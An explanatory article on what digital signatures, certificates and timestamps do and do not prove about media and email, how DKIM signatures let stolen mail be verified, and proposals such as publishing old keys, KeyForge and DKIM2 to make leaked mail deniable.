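# Digital signatures, trust networks and deniability as defences against synthetic media and blackmail

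## What does a digital signature prove, and what does it leave open?

Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video made or altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Both have become cheap to make, and two proposals for dealing with them take opposite approaches.

One proposal is to sign what you stand behind. A person, a newspaper or a camera attaches a digital signature to a file. The signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute and that anyone can check, so readers can judge the file by who signed it. Where no official body vouches for keys, people vouch for one another's. The other proposal is to let everything unsigned be deniable, meaning that it cannot convince a third party because others could have made it. A person embarrassed by an unsigned email or recording can then disown it, and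 a blackmailer or propagandist who stole the real one is less able to use it against them.

Digital signatures let a newspaper prove that a photograph is its own, and the same mathematics lets a thief prove that a stolen signed letter is real.

### How well detection works

As of 2026, people and software mostly cannot spot fake video. If they could, neither proposal would have much point. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers silent five-second clips of a single person speaking. The volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, recognised 76.0% of the genuine clips and caught 52.6% of the synthetic ones. Against one generator, LTX 2.3 working from a still image, they caught only 25.2%. They mistook genuine clips for fakes almost as often (24.0%), so they apparently could not tell that generator's output from genuine video.

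Nine software detectors did little better. They scored between 44.0 and 69.7 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation of real from fake. Much of the failure came from old training data. When the team retrained the best detector on clips from one newer generator, its score rose above 93 on three of the four commercial systems but stayed near 70 on the fourth. Retraining it on a different generator made it slightly worse on average. Results were similar for still images. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on high-quality fakes after rounds of recompression, cropping and other processing. The best off-the-shelf detector scored 55 on the same scale, and the best retrained one scored 75. For text, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of GPT-4o, now an old model, in which people mistook its output for human writing 77% of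 the time after a five-minute conversation.

Speech is unusual because listeners increasingly mistake genuine recordings for fakes. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated a 2021 online listening game with 1,768 players and 138 speech generators. Players identified 71.2% of the fakes, slightly fewer than the 72.9% in 2021, but accepted only 64.1% of the genuine recordings, down from 72.7%. Part of that fall may be due to a change in the recordings used, since two of the three collections that supplied the genuine clips appeared after 2021. The software detector in the same study was right 94.5% of the time, although such detectors often fail on speech from generators they were not trained on.

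### Hash, key pair and signature

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single bit of the file gives a very different result. Nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

Starling Lab's *Authenticated Attributes* (2024) compares the hash to the numbered plastic seal on a lorry's cargo doors. The receiver checks the number on the seal against the number that the shipper sent separately. If the driver had the only copy of the paperwork, he or she could fit a new seal and write in its number. Similarly, if someone can change both a file and the record of its hash, checking the hash won't reveal the change.

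With a digital signature, the parties don't need a separate record for every file. The signer's software generates a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. To sign a file, the software hashes it and computes a signature from the hash and the private key. To check the signature, the recipient's software hashes the file it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature is valid for that hash. The recipient needs to get only the public key from a trustworthy source, and only once.

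RSA, a signature scheme from the 1970s, can be worked out by hand with small numbers. Multiplying the primes 3 and 11 gives n = 33. The public key consists of n and a public exponent, here 3. The private exponent is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. As a result, the two exponents undo each other. In this example, the file's hash, or digest, is 4. "Mod 33" below means the remainder after division by 33.

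- Signing: 4⁷ mod 33 = 16,384 mod 33 = 16. The signature is 16.
- Checking: 16³ mod 33 = 4,096 mod 33 = 4. This matches the digest, so the signature is valid.

Now someone alters the file so that its digest becomes 5, but leaves the old signature in place. The checker still gets 4 from the signature but 5 from the file, so it rejects the file. The valid signature on 5 is 14, but the way to compute it uses the private exponent.

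A forger can easily defeat a signature that uses numbers this small. They could factor 33 into 3 × 11 and derive the private exponent just as the signer did, or keep making harmless edits to the altered file until its digest comes out as 4, which should take about 33 attempts. Real systems prevent both attacks by using much larger numbers. Their RSA keys are 2,048 bits or more, far beyond anyone's known ability to factor, and their hashes are 256 bits. They also put the hash into a fixed, padded format before signing, which blocks attacks that exploit the bare arithmetic.

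AI has begun to reduce some of these margins. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that the agents, working with cryptographers, had cut the cost of forging signatures under old 1,024-bit keys. Keys of 2,048 bits and above remain secure. A month later, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that both companies' unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography now protecting the internet. The statement named no algorithm and described no immediate threat to the public. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*, cited a New York Times report that the flaw is in a weaker version of elliptic curve cryptography, a family of methods that many signature schemes also use. The newer post-quantum standards use different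 mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

Anyone who can use such a break to compute private keys from public ones can sign anything in anybody's name and put any date on it.

### Certificates, revocation and timestamps

The mathematics links a signature to a key, but the key is only a number and doesn't identify its owner. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority, that a public key belongs to a particular person, organisation or device. Checking the certificate requires the authority's own public key, which may need a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a short list of root authorities that the maker of the browser or operating system has chosen to trust. People can also sign one another's keys without an authority, forming a web of trust in which a chain of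 signatures can connect strangers.

Signing keys sometimes leak. The remedy is to revoke the key or its certificate, which means announcing that it must no longer be trusted. Software that doesn't check for revocations will go on accepting a thief's signatures. Revocation also makes it unclear whether to trust earlier signatures. If a newspaper revokes its key in June, the date inside a signed photograph can't show that the newspaper signed it in March, because a thief with the key could have written that date.

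A trusted timestamp solves most of this problem. It is a signed statement by a third party that a given hash existed at a given time. Starling Lab compares this to a newspaper's classified advertisements. If the hash is printed there, anyone who keeps a copy of the paper can later confirm that the file existed by the time the paper was printed. To save space, the service can hash a whole day's hashes together and print a single value. After a key is stolen, its undated signatures can no longer be trusted, but those with an independent timestamp from before the theft still can.

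Revocation and timestamps leave two gaps. The owner of a signing key may not notice its theft for weeks, so the revocation date can fall well after the first forgery. And a timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain date, so anyone can get a new timestamp today for an old photograph. Starling Lab proposes usually believing the earlier of two conflicting versions, since a doctored copy cannot predate its original. That reasoning is sound for the files themselves, but comparing timestamps works only if someone registered the original before the forger registered the fake.

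### Four claims that people run together

When someone calls a file "verified", the word may cover any of four claims:

- The file is unaltered.
- This key signed it.
- This person controls the key.
- The content is true.

If the algorithm is sound, a valid signature proves that a particular key signed the file and that the file has not changed since. It does not prove that the content is true, because a photographer can doctor a picture before signing it. It also does not prove who controls the key. Evidence for that comes from a certificate or an acquaintance, and either can be wrong.

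A ministry can publish a false casualty figure under its own valid signature. The file is intact and the ministry owns and controls the key, but the figure is still false. The signature does prevent the ministry from later claiming that an enemy made the document up. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of signed media, gives the general rule that validated provenance data, meaning the recorded origin and editing history of a file, "is not proof that the content is true", and that how far to believe the content depends on how far one trusts the signer.

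A stolen key breaks a different step, the one from the key to the person. Suppose a thief copies a politician's private key and signs a forged confession with it. The signature correctly shows that the politician's key signed the file and that the file has not changed since. It cannot show who used the key, because the computation is the same whoever runs it. The signature identifies the politician only if the politician had sole control of the key at the time of signing, and malware on a laptop or an assistant who knows the password breaks that condition. This matters for non-repudiation, the property that a third party can be convinced who signed something whatever the signer later says. A signer who regrets a genuine document has a reason to report the key stolen, and the third party then has to weigh that claim using ordinary evidence.

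A false caption can deceive readers even when all four claims hold. In 2022 a photograph of protesting Dutch farmers circulated as a picture of that year's protests, but Reuters established that it dated from 2019. If the photographer had signed it in 2019, the file would be unaltered, the key and the name would be right, and the picture would show a real farmers' protest. Only the caption would be false, and it is not part of the signed file. A timestamp from 2019 would expose the error, and so would a place and date signed together with the image, if they stayed attached and somebody checked them.

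### A proof for one reader only

Anyone who has the public key can verify a signature. A writer who wants to convince only the recipient can use an older and simpler tool, a message authentication code, for which the two parties share a secret key. Ana computes a short tag from her message and the key, then sends the message and the tag to Ben. Ben uses the key to compute the tag again from the message he received. If the two tags match, someone who holds the key wrote the message, and nobody changed it on the way. Ben knows that he did not write it, so Ana did.

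Now Ben takes the message to a newspaper. The newspaper cannot check the tag without the key, and if Ben hands over the key, it learns only that someone who had the key made the tag. Ben had the key, so he could have written the message himself and computed a valid tag for it. The tag convinced Ben that the message came from Ana because he knew he hadn't written it himself, but the newspaper cannot be sure of that. If Ana had used a signature, Ben could have proved his case, because he could not have made her signature himself.

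This is the simplest case of deniability, and it offers more than an ordinary unsigned message does. Ana can deny sending either kind of message, but only the authentication code assures Ben that the message came from her.

The tag gives Ana cryptographic deniability, which means the mathematics can't prove that she wrote the message. It doesn't guarantee social deniability, which depends on what people believe. Ana or Ben could have made the tag, as could a thief who copied the key from Ben's computer, but a newspaper that thinks Ben is honest may print the message anyway. The newspaper may also have server logs, or notice that the message mentions things only Ana knew. None of this evidence depends on the tag, so changing the algorithm wouldn't remove it.

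### Early versions of the signing proposal

The forum post *Countering AI disinformation and deep fakes with digital signatures* responds to CopyCop, a network of websites that used language models to rewrite real news stories as propaganda. The post proposes that legitimate news sources sign their original stories, photographs and video, and that browsers check the signatures automatically. A picture could carry layered signatures from the camera, the photographer and the publisher. Anonymous writers could sign under a lasting pseudonym and build a reputation, and rating services could score publishers for reliability.

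The post suggests signing every frame of a video together with a frame number or timestamp, so that selective editing leaves a gap in the sequence. This would reveal a cut in the middle of an interview, but a clip that starts late or stops early has no gap. If a clip began at frame 3,000, the viewer would know that earlier frames were missing but not what they showed, and would need a signed total frame count to know whether any were missing from the end. Each frame would also need an identifier for its recording, or a forger could splice together frames from two recordings.

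Commenters raised objections that are still made today. One was that CopyCop can sign its stories too. The post's defender agreed, but replied that a story from a known reputable source would carry more weight than one from a known source of disinformation. That is fair, but it relies on the reader's knowledge of sources rather than on the signature. Another commenter pointed out that publishers crop, resize and recompress nearly everything, and each such change breaks the original signature. The proposed fix is for the editor to wrap the signed original in another signature, but a reader who has only the cropped version must then trust the editor about what was removed. The commenter most doubtful that the idea would happen cited the complexity of deciding whose keys to trust, with no authority to say who is responsible for a forged or compromised key. The reply about leaked keys was that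 the owner revokes the key and issues a new one, although old signatures then lose credibility. Trusted timestamps would reduce that loss.

In a social-media post that January, the mathematician Terence Tao (2024) gave a clearer rationale for the proposal by separating two aims. Watermarks and forensic detection are meant to stop people mistaking deepfakes for genuine material, while signatures and provenance records are meant to stop people dismissing genuine material as fake. Tao wrote that most of the debate had focused on catching fakes, where the technology is weak because AI can be trained to pass any given test of authenticity. Measures against fakes also tend to make people doubt genuine items. He thought confirming genuine items was at least as important and much more feasible, and he pointed to C2PA, an industry specification for signed provenance data, as a promising standard.

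Later measurements mostly support Tao's view. Detectors do fall behind new generators, and the listeners in Müller and Choong's study had become worse at avoiding the error that Tao wanted signatures to correct. But a signature corrects that error only for signed material, and only for people who see the result of the check.

People who replied to Tao worried more about the keys than about the mathematics. One predicted that state agencies would break or backdoor the system, and that courts would then face "cryptographically secure" fakes. Tao answered that breaking a well-designed component such as SHA-2, the family of hash functions that includes SHA-256, would take a mathematical breakthrough. The critic replied that C2PA's own threat model assumes attackers do not have the private keys, and that an agency with a gag order does not need a breakthrough. The weaknesses that Anthropic and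 OpenAI announced in December 2026 show that such breakthroughs do happen. Nothing public suggests that SHA-2 is affected, but the critic's point about keys holds whether or not SHA-2 is secure.

Another respondent objected to the scheme's purpose, saying that provenance for all media would greatly help mass surveillance. The respondent would probably choose a world full of fakes over one in which everything a person does is verifiably traceable to them. Email users already have some of that traceability because of DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the standard by which a mail provider's server signs outgoing messages, whether or not the sender knows about it.

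## Why do email signatures help blackmailers, and can that be undone?

Early email didn't verify who had sent a message. Any server could send mail that appeared to come from a bank, and spammers exploited this. DKIM, standardised in 2007, addresses the problem by having the sender's mail provider sign each outgoing message. The receiving server checks the signature, uses the result to filter spam and delivers the message, usually within minutes. But the signature stays with the message in the mailbox, so someone who steals the message years later can still use the signature to convince strangers that the text is genuine.

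### What a DKIM signature covers

In *KeyForge*, Specter, Park and Green, who propose a replacement for DKIM, break the protocol into three steps:

1. The sending provider generates a key pair and publishes the public key in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names.
2. For each outgoing message, the provider's server hashes the text and most of the headers, such as the sender, date and subject. It signs the result and adds the signature as an extra header, with a note of where to find the public key.
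3. The receiving server looks up the key in the DNS and checks the signature.

*Thinking About DKIM and Surveillance*, a message that the security researcher Stephen Farrell sent to a mailing list in October 2019, is a typical example. One header contains the signing domain (computer science at Trinity College Dublin), the name of the key, the time of signing to the second, the list of signed headers, a hash of the body and the signature. The receiving server fetched the key, found the signature valid and recorded this in another header.

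The signature shows that a server with the department's key signed this text with Farrell's address on the From line. Providers normally make people log in before they can send from an address, so a valid signature is good evidence that a message came from a particular account. It doesn't show who typed the message, because anyone with the password gets the same signature as the owner.

The same message also carries a PGP signature. PGP lets users sign and encrypt mail with keys they keep themselves. S/MIME does the same but relies on certificates from an authority to identify each key's owner. Either kind of signature is better evidence about the person than DKIM is, because the provider normally doesn't have the key and a stolen mail password isn't enough to forge a signature. Farrell chose to use PGP, whereas the provider decides whether to use DKIM, and most users never see the DKIM header.

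Since the provider signs mail on its way out, the copy in the sender's own Sent folder usually has no signature. If a thief breaks into a mailbox, most of the signed emails in it are therefore ones that other people sent to the owner. The signed copies of the owner's own emails are in the recipients' mailboxes, where the owner can't protect or delete them.

### How journalists have checked leaked mail

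The best-known use of DKIM on stolen mail came in 2016, when WikiLeaks published emails from the Google account of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. According to Matthew Green's *Ok Google* (2020), the source of the emails was murky, so WikiLeaks showed each message's DKIM result and explained the check to journalists. ProPublica used DKIM in 2017 to check emails that Donald Trump's lawyer Marc Kasowitz had allegedly sent to a critic. The Associated Press used it in 2018 to check the leaked emails of a Russian lawyer who had met Donald Trump Jr., and has released its checking software for others to use.

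In 2020, people who had obtained the contents of an alleged Hunter Biden laptop gave the security researcher Rob Graham a single email from 2015 to check. Google had stopped using the key that signed it, but other people had kept copies of the matching public key, so Graham could still verify the signature. Verifying one email's signature does not authenticate the other files on the laptop.

*How Bloomberg News Vetted the Epstein Emails* (Bloomberg News, 2025) describes a much larger check. Bloomberg's journalists tested thousands of emails to and from the disgraced financier Jeffrey Epstein, using cryptographic analysis, metadata and outside corroboration. Four independent experts reviewed the methods. The journalists could strongly authenticate only a portion of the emails. They found no meaningful evidence of fakery, but did find signs that someone had deleted some messages.

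Many genuine messages fail a DKIM check or have no signature. The file may be a sender's copy, the public key may be lost, or exporting the mailbox may have changed a few characters. The lack of a valid signature is therefore only weak evidence that a message is fake, although a valid one is strong evidence that it is genuine. Signatures on single messages also don't show whether others are missing, so a leaker can mislead readers by leaving out the replies.

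All of these are cases of publication. Green, and Specter and colleagues, infer from the incentives of thieves, rather than from known blackmail cases, that DKIM also helps blackmailers. The victim already knows whether an email is real, but the signature could convince everyone else, even if the email comes from an anonymous criminal. That should make a threat to publish more frightening and a stolen mailbox easier to sell.

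How much a signature helps a blackmailer depends on how readily people believe leaks without one. Green argues that it helps a good deal, because news organisations would not have bothered with DKIM if the content of the emails had been convincing enough. That is fair evidence about careful editors, but weaker evidence about a victim's spouse or employer, who may well believe a screenshot. Specter and colleagues concede that the 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails might have happened without DKIM, since people would have found other ways to verify the mail of such a prominent target. Their concern is scale. Reporters work slowly and will only ever check a few leaks, but software can check the signatures on anybody's mail in moments.

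### Publishing the old keys

DKIM's designers give different accounts of whether they foresaw this. Jim Fenton, a co-author of the standard, wrote in a 2016 mailing-list post, *DKIM Key Sizes*, that he recalled no discussion of it before the Podesta leak. Another co-author, Jon Callas, wrote in the message Farrell was answering in 2019 that the designers had considered it and were concerned, but not enough to delay DKIM. He described the Podesta check as exactly what they had not wanted. Neither thinks lasting proof of authorship was a goal.

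For some years, weak keys limited the problem. In 2012 the researcher Zachary Harris pointed out that Google and several other companies were signing with 512-bit RSA keys, which an attacker could crack in hours on rented computers. He sent forged emails from Google's founders to demonstrate this. Providers then moved to keys of 1,024 or 2,048 bits, which stopped the forgeries but also made every signature into evidence that would last for years.

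Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, proposed that email providers replace their signing keys every few weeks and publish the old private keys, which needs no new cryptography. In the small RSA example earlier, that would mean announcing that the private exponent is 7. Anyone could then compute 5⁷ mod 33 = 14, the valid signature on the altered file. If Google published an old key, anyone could write an email from any Gmail user, date it to the period of that key and give it a valid signature. A signature on a stolen email from that period would therefore no longer prove that the email was genuine. New mail would still be safe from spoofing because the current key would still be secret.

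Green asked Google to start with its keys from 2016 and earlier, one of which had been in use for four years. He also pointed out that attackers might already have stolen some of them. If so, keeping the keys secret lets those attackers forge old mail that everybody else still trusts.

Replacing the keys without publishing the private halves wouldn't be enough, because other people keep the public halves. *The DKIM Public Key Archive* describes a collection of about a million public keys, which its organisers have used to verify old leaks. The DNS doesn't list a domain's DKIM keys, so a collector has to know each key's name, and the archive depends on contributions from users. Some names are easy to guess, such as Gmail's 20230601, which is the date of the change. Green's scheme deals with such archives, because an archived public key can then show only that a message matches a private key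 that everybody has.

Publishing the key does not protect against a hacker who acts quickly. If the hacker publishes an email before the provider has published the key, no outsider could have forged the signature yet. The email then remains verifiable permanently, as long as someone recorded when it appeared. Green accepts this but thinks it matters less, because the main danger is that a hacker who breaks in today can prove that years-old mail is authentic.

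Recipients can also keep their proof without publishing anything, by sending the hash of each message to a timestamping service when it arrives. They can later show that the signed message existed before the signing key was published. Green calls this clever but "basically irrelevant", because it takes a more determined adversary than usual. He is probably right about hackers who break in long after the mail arrives. His argument is weaker for a blackmailer who was the original recipient, such as a former partner or a business associate, who has the mail from the first day and can timestamp it for almost nothing. Probably few such people would think to do this in advance, but mail software could do it automatically.

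Another objection is that the public benefits when journalists can verify politicians' leaked mail. Green replies that this benefit comes from rewarding theft, and that thieves are rewarded even when the victim has done nothing wrong. He thinks the practice has seemed acceptable only because the best-known victims were political figures many people were happy to see exposed. Customers never asked for lasting signatures, and anyone who wants them can use tools made for that. Ian Jackson (2023), in *DKIM: rotate and publish your keys*, admits that the plan "sounds a bit like lying", since it deliberately casts doubt on things that are true. He argues that the doubt concerns private facts that outsiders have no right to verify.

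This is a conflict between privacy and public knowledge that cryptography can't settle. The Epstein emails show the downside of Green's proposal. If the providers had published their old keys, Bloomberg News would have had to rely on metadata and corroboration, which are slower and less conclusive. Bloomberg might well have published the story anyway, since it also used those methods and could strongly authenticate only some of the emails. A smaller newsroom with a less famous subject might have had to drop the story.

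Fenton doubted that DKIM should be responsible for solving this problem. He wrote that anyone who cares about deniability should want it for yesterday's mail as well as last year's, and that too few people care for any change to catch on. He suggested that the real trouble in 2016 was that the emails leaked at all, which is true but doesn't help people whose mail has already leaked. He also suggested that privacy-minded providers could let users send unsigned mail, but Jackson notes that other systems tend to reject such mail, put it in spam folders or silently delete it.

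In 2016 Callas suggested two simpler approaches. Providers could use keys of 600 to 700 bits, strong enough to last until delivery but weak enough to break later, or the receiving server could delete the signature after checking it. Specter and colleagues reject both. Nobody can say when every potential forger will be able to break a short key, and until then only some can. Deleting signatures relies on the recipient, who may be the person the sender has to fear. A receiving server also may not know whether it is the last server to handle a message, and if it forwards the message, the next server will need the signature.

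Advances in codebreaking may eventually make some email signatures easier to forge, which should reduce their value as evidence without anyone having to consent. Google DeepMind's agents have made 1,024-bit RSA keys easier to attack, and Farrell's department was still signing with a key of that size in 2019. But at first only a few well-equipped attackers will be able to forge signatures under such keys, which is the situation Green warned about with stolen keys.

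### Who publishes keys today

Jackson wrote dkim-rotate, a program that automates Green's proposal. According to its documentation, it generates new keys on a schedule, puts the public halves in the DNS and later publishes the expired private keys on a web server. Leaked mail becomes deniable within a few days, once the longest expected delivery time has passed. The program also adds a header to each message that warns anyone who later checks the signature about the published keys. It runs on an operator's own mail server and has ready-made support for the mail program Exim. Jackson reported that it had run on his own system for a year without a fault.

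As of late 2026, no large provider appears to publish its old private keys. Fastmail, a mid-sized provider, at least withdraws its old public keys. In August 2023 Jackson could still verify a Fastmail message from 31 July, but Fastmail had already withdrawn the key for one from 22 July. He guessed that it changed keys every two or three weeks. It did not release the matching private keys, so an organisation that regularly saved the public keys could still check old mail.

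Large providers know about the idea. In a 2020 discussion, *DKIM key rotation best practice*, Brandon Long of Google described publishing private keys as basically a mechanism for plausible deniability. In the same discussion, Mike Specter (2020) quoted Farrell, who agreed and said he would like to see the mechanism "well-defined and used". Google has not explained why it doesn't publish its keys, and Green called its reluctance a mystery. One plausible reason is that the provider would have to deal with lost mail and complaints if it botched a key change, while the benefit goes to customers who mostly don't know they have a problem.

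### KeyForge and TimeForge

With dkim-rotate, a message stays provable for days. Specter and colleagues wanted to shorten that to minutes, but changing DNS keys that often would be impractical because operators often make such changes by hand, mistakes stop mail from getting through, and DNS servers keep old answers for a while. They therefore designed forward-forgeable signatures. The public key stays the same for a long time, up to two years in their tests, while the signer releases small pieces of secret information that make past signatures forgeable but leave future ones secure.

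KeyForge, the main proposal, does this with a tree of keys. A master key generates a key for each year, each year key generates month keys, and so on through days to 15-minute slots. A key can generate every key below it but none above or beside it. The server signs each message with the key for the slot that contains the time 15 minutes ahead, and publishes that key five minutes after the slot ends, to allow for inaccurate clocks. A message therefore becomes forgeable 20 to 35 minutes after the server sends it. Anyone can then forge mail for that slot from any of the provider's users to any recipient.

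The tree keeps the published data small. When a day ends, a single day key replaces that day's 96 slot keys, which anyone can derive from it. With a well-balanced four-level tree, the published keys take up about 4 kilobytes on average over two years. Without the tree, they would take up 4.5 megabytes.

A message that arrives after its key is public looks like a forgery, so the delay before publishing the key has to be longer than most deliveries take. The team measured delivery times in the Podesta emails, which WikiLeaks had published with their delivery records intact. Of 48,246 messages with readable times, 47,349, or 98%, had arrived in under 12 minutes. Some of the rest would need special treatment. For example, certain spam filters deliberately hold up the first message from an unknown sender, so the paper suggests allowing an extra 17 minutes when a server first writes to a new domain.

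With TimeForge, the mail provider doesn't have to publish keys. The scheme relies on a public timekeeping service that regularly issues signed statements of the current time. Instead of an ordinary signature, the sending server attaches a mathematical proof that whoever made it has either a valid signature on the message or a time statement from after the deadline. The proof doesn't reveal which. Before the deadline, no such time statement exists, so the proof must come from someone with the signature. Afterwards, anyone can use a published time statement to produce the same kind of proof for any message.

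Specter and colleagues measured both schemes on a 2017 laptop. One version of KeyForge (B) uses newer mathematics, and the other (C) uses chains of ordinary signatures.

| Scheme | Signature size | Time to sign | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKIM with 2,048-bit RSA | 256 bytes | 0.93 ms | 0.05 ms |
| KeyForge B | 98 bytes | 0.34 ms | 3.36 ms |
| KeyForge C | 160 bytes | 0.13 ms | 0.13 ms |
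| TimeForge | 841 bytes | 24.58 ms | 23.24 ms |

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports a 42% reduction in signature size, but the sizes it lists give 62% for version B and 38% for version C. It also reports that version C produces 17,197 signatures a second, which implies about 0.06 milliseconds each, instead of the 0.13 it lists. Neither discrepancy changes the conclusion that KeyForge is efficient enough to use. Checking a signature takes longer than with RSA, but reading and hashing an average email took 10 milliseconds in the same tests, and the network adds more. TimeForge is much slower, and its designers present it as a proof of concept.

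Neither scheme stops a thief who watches a mailbox continuously and publishes each message as it arrives. The paper therefore adds forge-on-request, which lets any user ask another provider's server to sign an email with any content, addressed only to that user. If Ben can get a validly signed email "from Ana" whenever he likes, a signed email from Ana in his mailbox proves nothing to anyone else. Ben isn't fooled, because he knows which emails he requested. Spammers gain nothing, since they can send such forgeries only to themselves. The thief can still prove that he has access to the mailbox, but not that any particular message is real. This protection needs extra traffic between servers and a separate signature for each receiving domain, so the team considers plain KeyForge more realistic.

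Farrell liked the paper but didn't think it offered a usable solution yet. He pointed out that another internet protocol already changed its public keys every hour, so frequent DNS changes are possible once software handles them. If he is right, Green's simpler method could be nearly as fast as KeyForge. He thought someone leaking mail in real time would more likely leak the text alone, without the headers that carry the signature. He also thought TimeForge was too complex to be adopted, and that it was unrealistic to start by replacing a system everyone already uses. His worry that the tree method would give some central party everyone's keys seems less serious, because each provider in KeyForge holds the master key only for its own tree.

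Both schemes assume that nobody will accept an email as genuine on someone's word alone, so they don't help where a court or newspaper trusts the provider's logs. They mainly help against a thief who has the emails but no reputation for honesty and no cooperation from the provider.

### Deniable chat, and whether people accept the denial

Chat programs have offered this kind of deniability for longer than email has. In Off-the-Record Messaging, a protocol from 2004, the two parties' devices agree on a shared key and authenticate each message with it, as Ana and Ben did in the earlier example. The protocol also publishes authentication keys after use, so that outsiders as well as the two parties could have made the tags. Green later proposed the same idea for email. Signal likewise authenticates messages with keys that both parties can compute, so a recipient could fabricate a conversation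 that passes the cryptographic checks.

Email can't simply copy this. To agree on a key, the sender needs to exchange messages with the recipient or at least have the recipient's public key. A mail server often can't determine where a message will end up, because the address may forward to another provider or to a mailing list. Specter and colleagues also argue that the problem is fundamental, because if any server that handles a message can verify its origin from that message alone, whoever has the message can use it to prove its origin to someone else. Their schemes avoid this by making the proof expire or by letting recipients ask for forgeries.

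*Is Cryptographic Deniability Sufficient?* (Reitinger, Malkin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people believe such denials by surveying 1,200 people about a courtroom dispute over who had written a message. A denial alone was not effective. Participants were much more likely to believe the denial if they could use a tool for faking screenshots, or had heard that one existed. Testimony from a cryptographer that there was no cryptographic evidence of authorship also helped, but less.

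Courts seem to pay little attention to the cryptography. *Real-World Deniability in Messaging* (Collins, Colombo and Huguenin-Dumittan, 2025) examined 140 Swiss court cases with chat messages as evidence and found none that considered deniability. It proposes that messaging apps let people edit the messages stored on their own phones, so that even people without technical skill could forge a conversation.

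These results suggest that publishing old DKIM keys would do little for a blackmail victim if only cryptographers knew about it. A website where anyone could forge an old email from anyone else and see it pass the standard check would probably be more persuasive. This extrapolates from chat to email, since neither study tested denials of emails whose signing keys had been published. The people who would notice the keys themselves are those who now run DKIM checks, mostly journalists and technically skilled leakers.

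### What DKIM2 would change

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets email standards, is working on a successor to DKIM called DKIM2. According to the IETF's *DomainKeys Identified Mail v2*, it mainly targets messages that spammers re-send in bulk with someone else's valid signature, changes that break signatures in transit, and bounce messages that go to people who never sent the original. Its main goals do not include making stolen mail deniable.

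*DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), in its draft of 1 November 2026, would have each server that forwards a message add its own signature. Each signature would cover the time and, normally, the sender and recipient addresses that the servers used for that delivery. Under the present system, the provider may sign the To line that the reader sees, but that line doesn't have to match the address to which the server delivered the message.

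A thief with a DKIM2 message could therefore prove more than a thief can today, showing which mailbox the sender's provider had addressed the email to as well as what it said. This applies even to blind copies. The draft forbids servers from revealing a blind-copied address to the other recipients, but the blind-copied person's own copy has to include their address in the signed data. Someone who stole that copy could prove a connection that the sender meant to hide. The draft's security section doesn't discuss stolen mail, so the benefit to a blackmailer is an inference from the design.

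DKIM2's time limit on signatures doesn't make old mail deniable. A receiving server must not treat a message as fully verified if any of its signatures was more than 14 days old on arrival. This rule helps servers detect re-sent mail, but it limits a signature's age at delivery, not when somebody can check it, so anyone who has the public key can run the same check ten years later. DKIM2 keys are stored in the same place in the DNS as today's keys, so existing methods of archiving them should still work. Receiving servers must also support a post-quantum signature method, and if providers use it, their signatures should be harder to forge in future than today's RSA ones.

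The accompanying guidance, Herr's *DKIM2 Best Practices* (2026), warns that the signed addresses can reveal where a user privately forwards mail, and suggests using aliases to prevent this. DKIM2 also records changes to a message so that a recipient can reconstruct the earlier version. If a company's filter removes a credit card number, this record could put the number back into the headers, so Herr recommends that filters leave the details out of the record. The guidance tells providers to change their keys regularly but doesn't mention publishing the old private keys. It also advises them to add both DKIM and DKIM2 signatures during the transition, so for some years a stolen message may carry two proofs of authenticity.

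Green's remedy would still work for a DKIM2 message sent directly from one provider to another, although the sending provider would have to publish its old keys for both systems if they were different. Forwarded mail would be harder to make deniable, because each later signature covers the message's hashes and all the earlier signatures. Suppose the sender's provider publishes its old key but a mailing list that forwarded the message does not. The list's signature would still show that this exact text passed through the list at the stated time, and nobody outside the list could have forged that signature. The email would become deniable only if every organisation that signed it along the way published its key.

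## What does a signed software commit prove?

An email signature covers one message, so it can't show whether somebody deleted others from the same mailbox. Git, the program most software developers use to record changes to their code, keeps a project's files and their history in a repository. It links the entries in that history, called commits, so nobody can remove one from the middle unnoticed. Git works on any kind of file, so writers and researchers can use it too.

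### What a commit contains

According to *Git's Core Data Model*, a commit contains a snapshot of all the files, a message, and the ID of the previous commit (its parent). It also names the author and the committer (the person who added the work to the repository), with a time for each. The commit's ID is a hash of all this. The snapshot is stored as a list of file hashes, so changing a comma in any file changes the commit's ID.

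Suppose Ana keeps notes on a negotiation. The IDs below are invented and shortened, since real ones have 40 characters.

| Commit | Change to the notes | Author and date | Parent | ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "We meet on Monday." | Ana, 3 March | none | 3f1a |
| 2 | adds "Ben will bring the contract." | Ana, 4 March | 3f1a | 9c42 |
| 3 | adds "Ben accepted the price." | Ana, 5 March | 9c42 | e07d |

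Ben wants the first note to say Tuesday. If he edits it, commit 1 gets a new ID, say 71b8. Commit 2 still names 3f1a as its parent, so he has to change that to 71b8, which gives commit 2 a new ID. He then has to update commit 3 the same way. This takes seconds, but the last commit's ID will no longer be e07d. Anyone who wrote down e07d on 5 March can tell that the history has changed. If nobody did, Ben's version looks as valid as Ana's.

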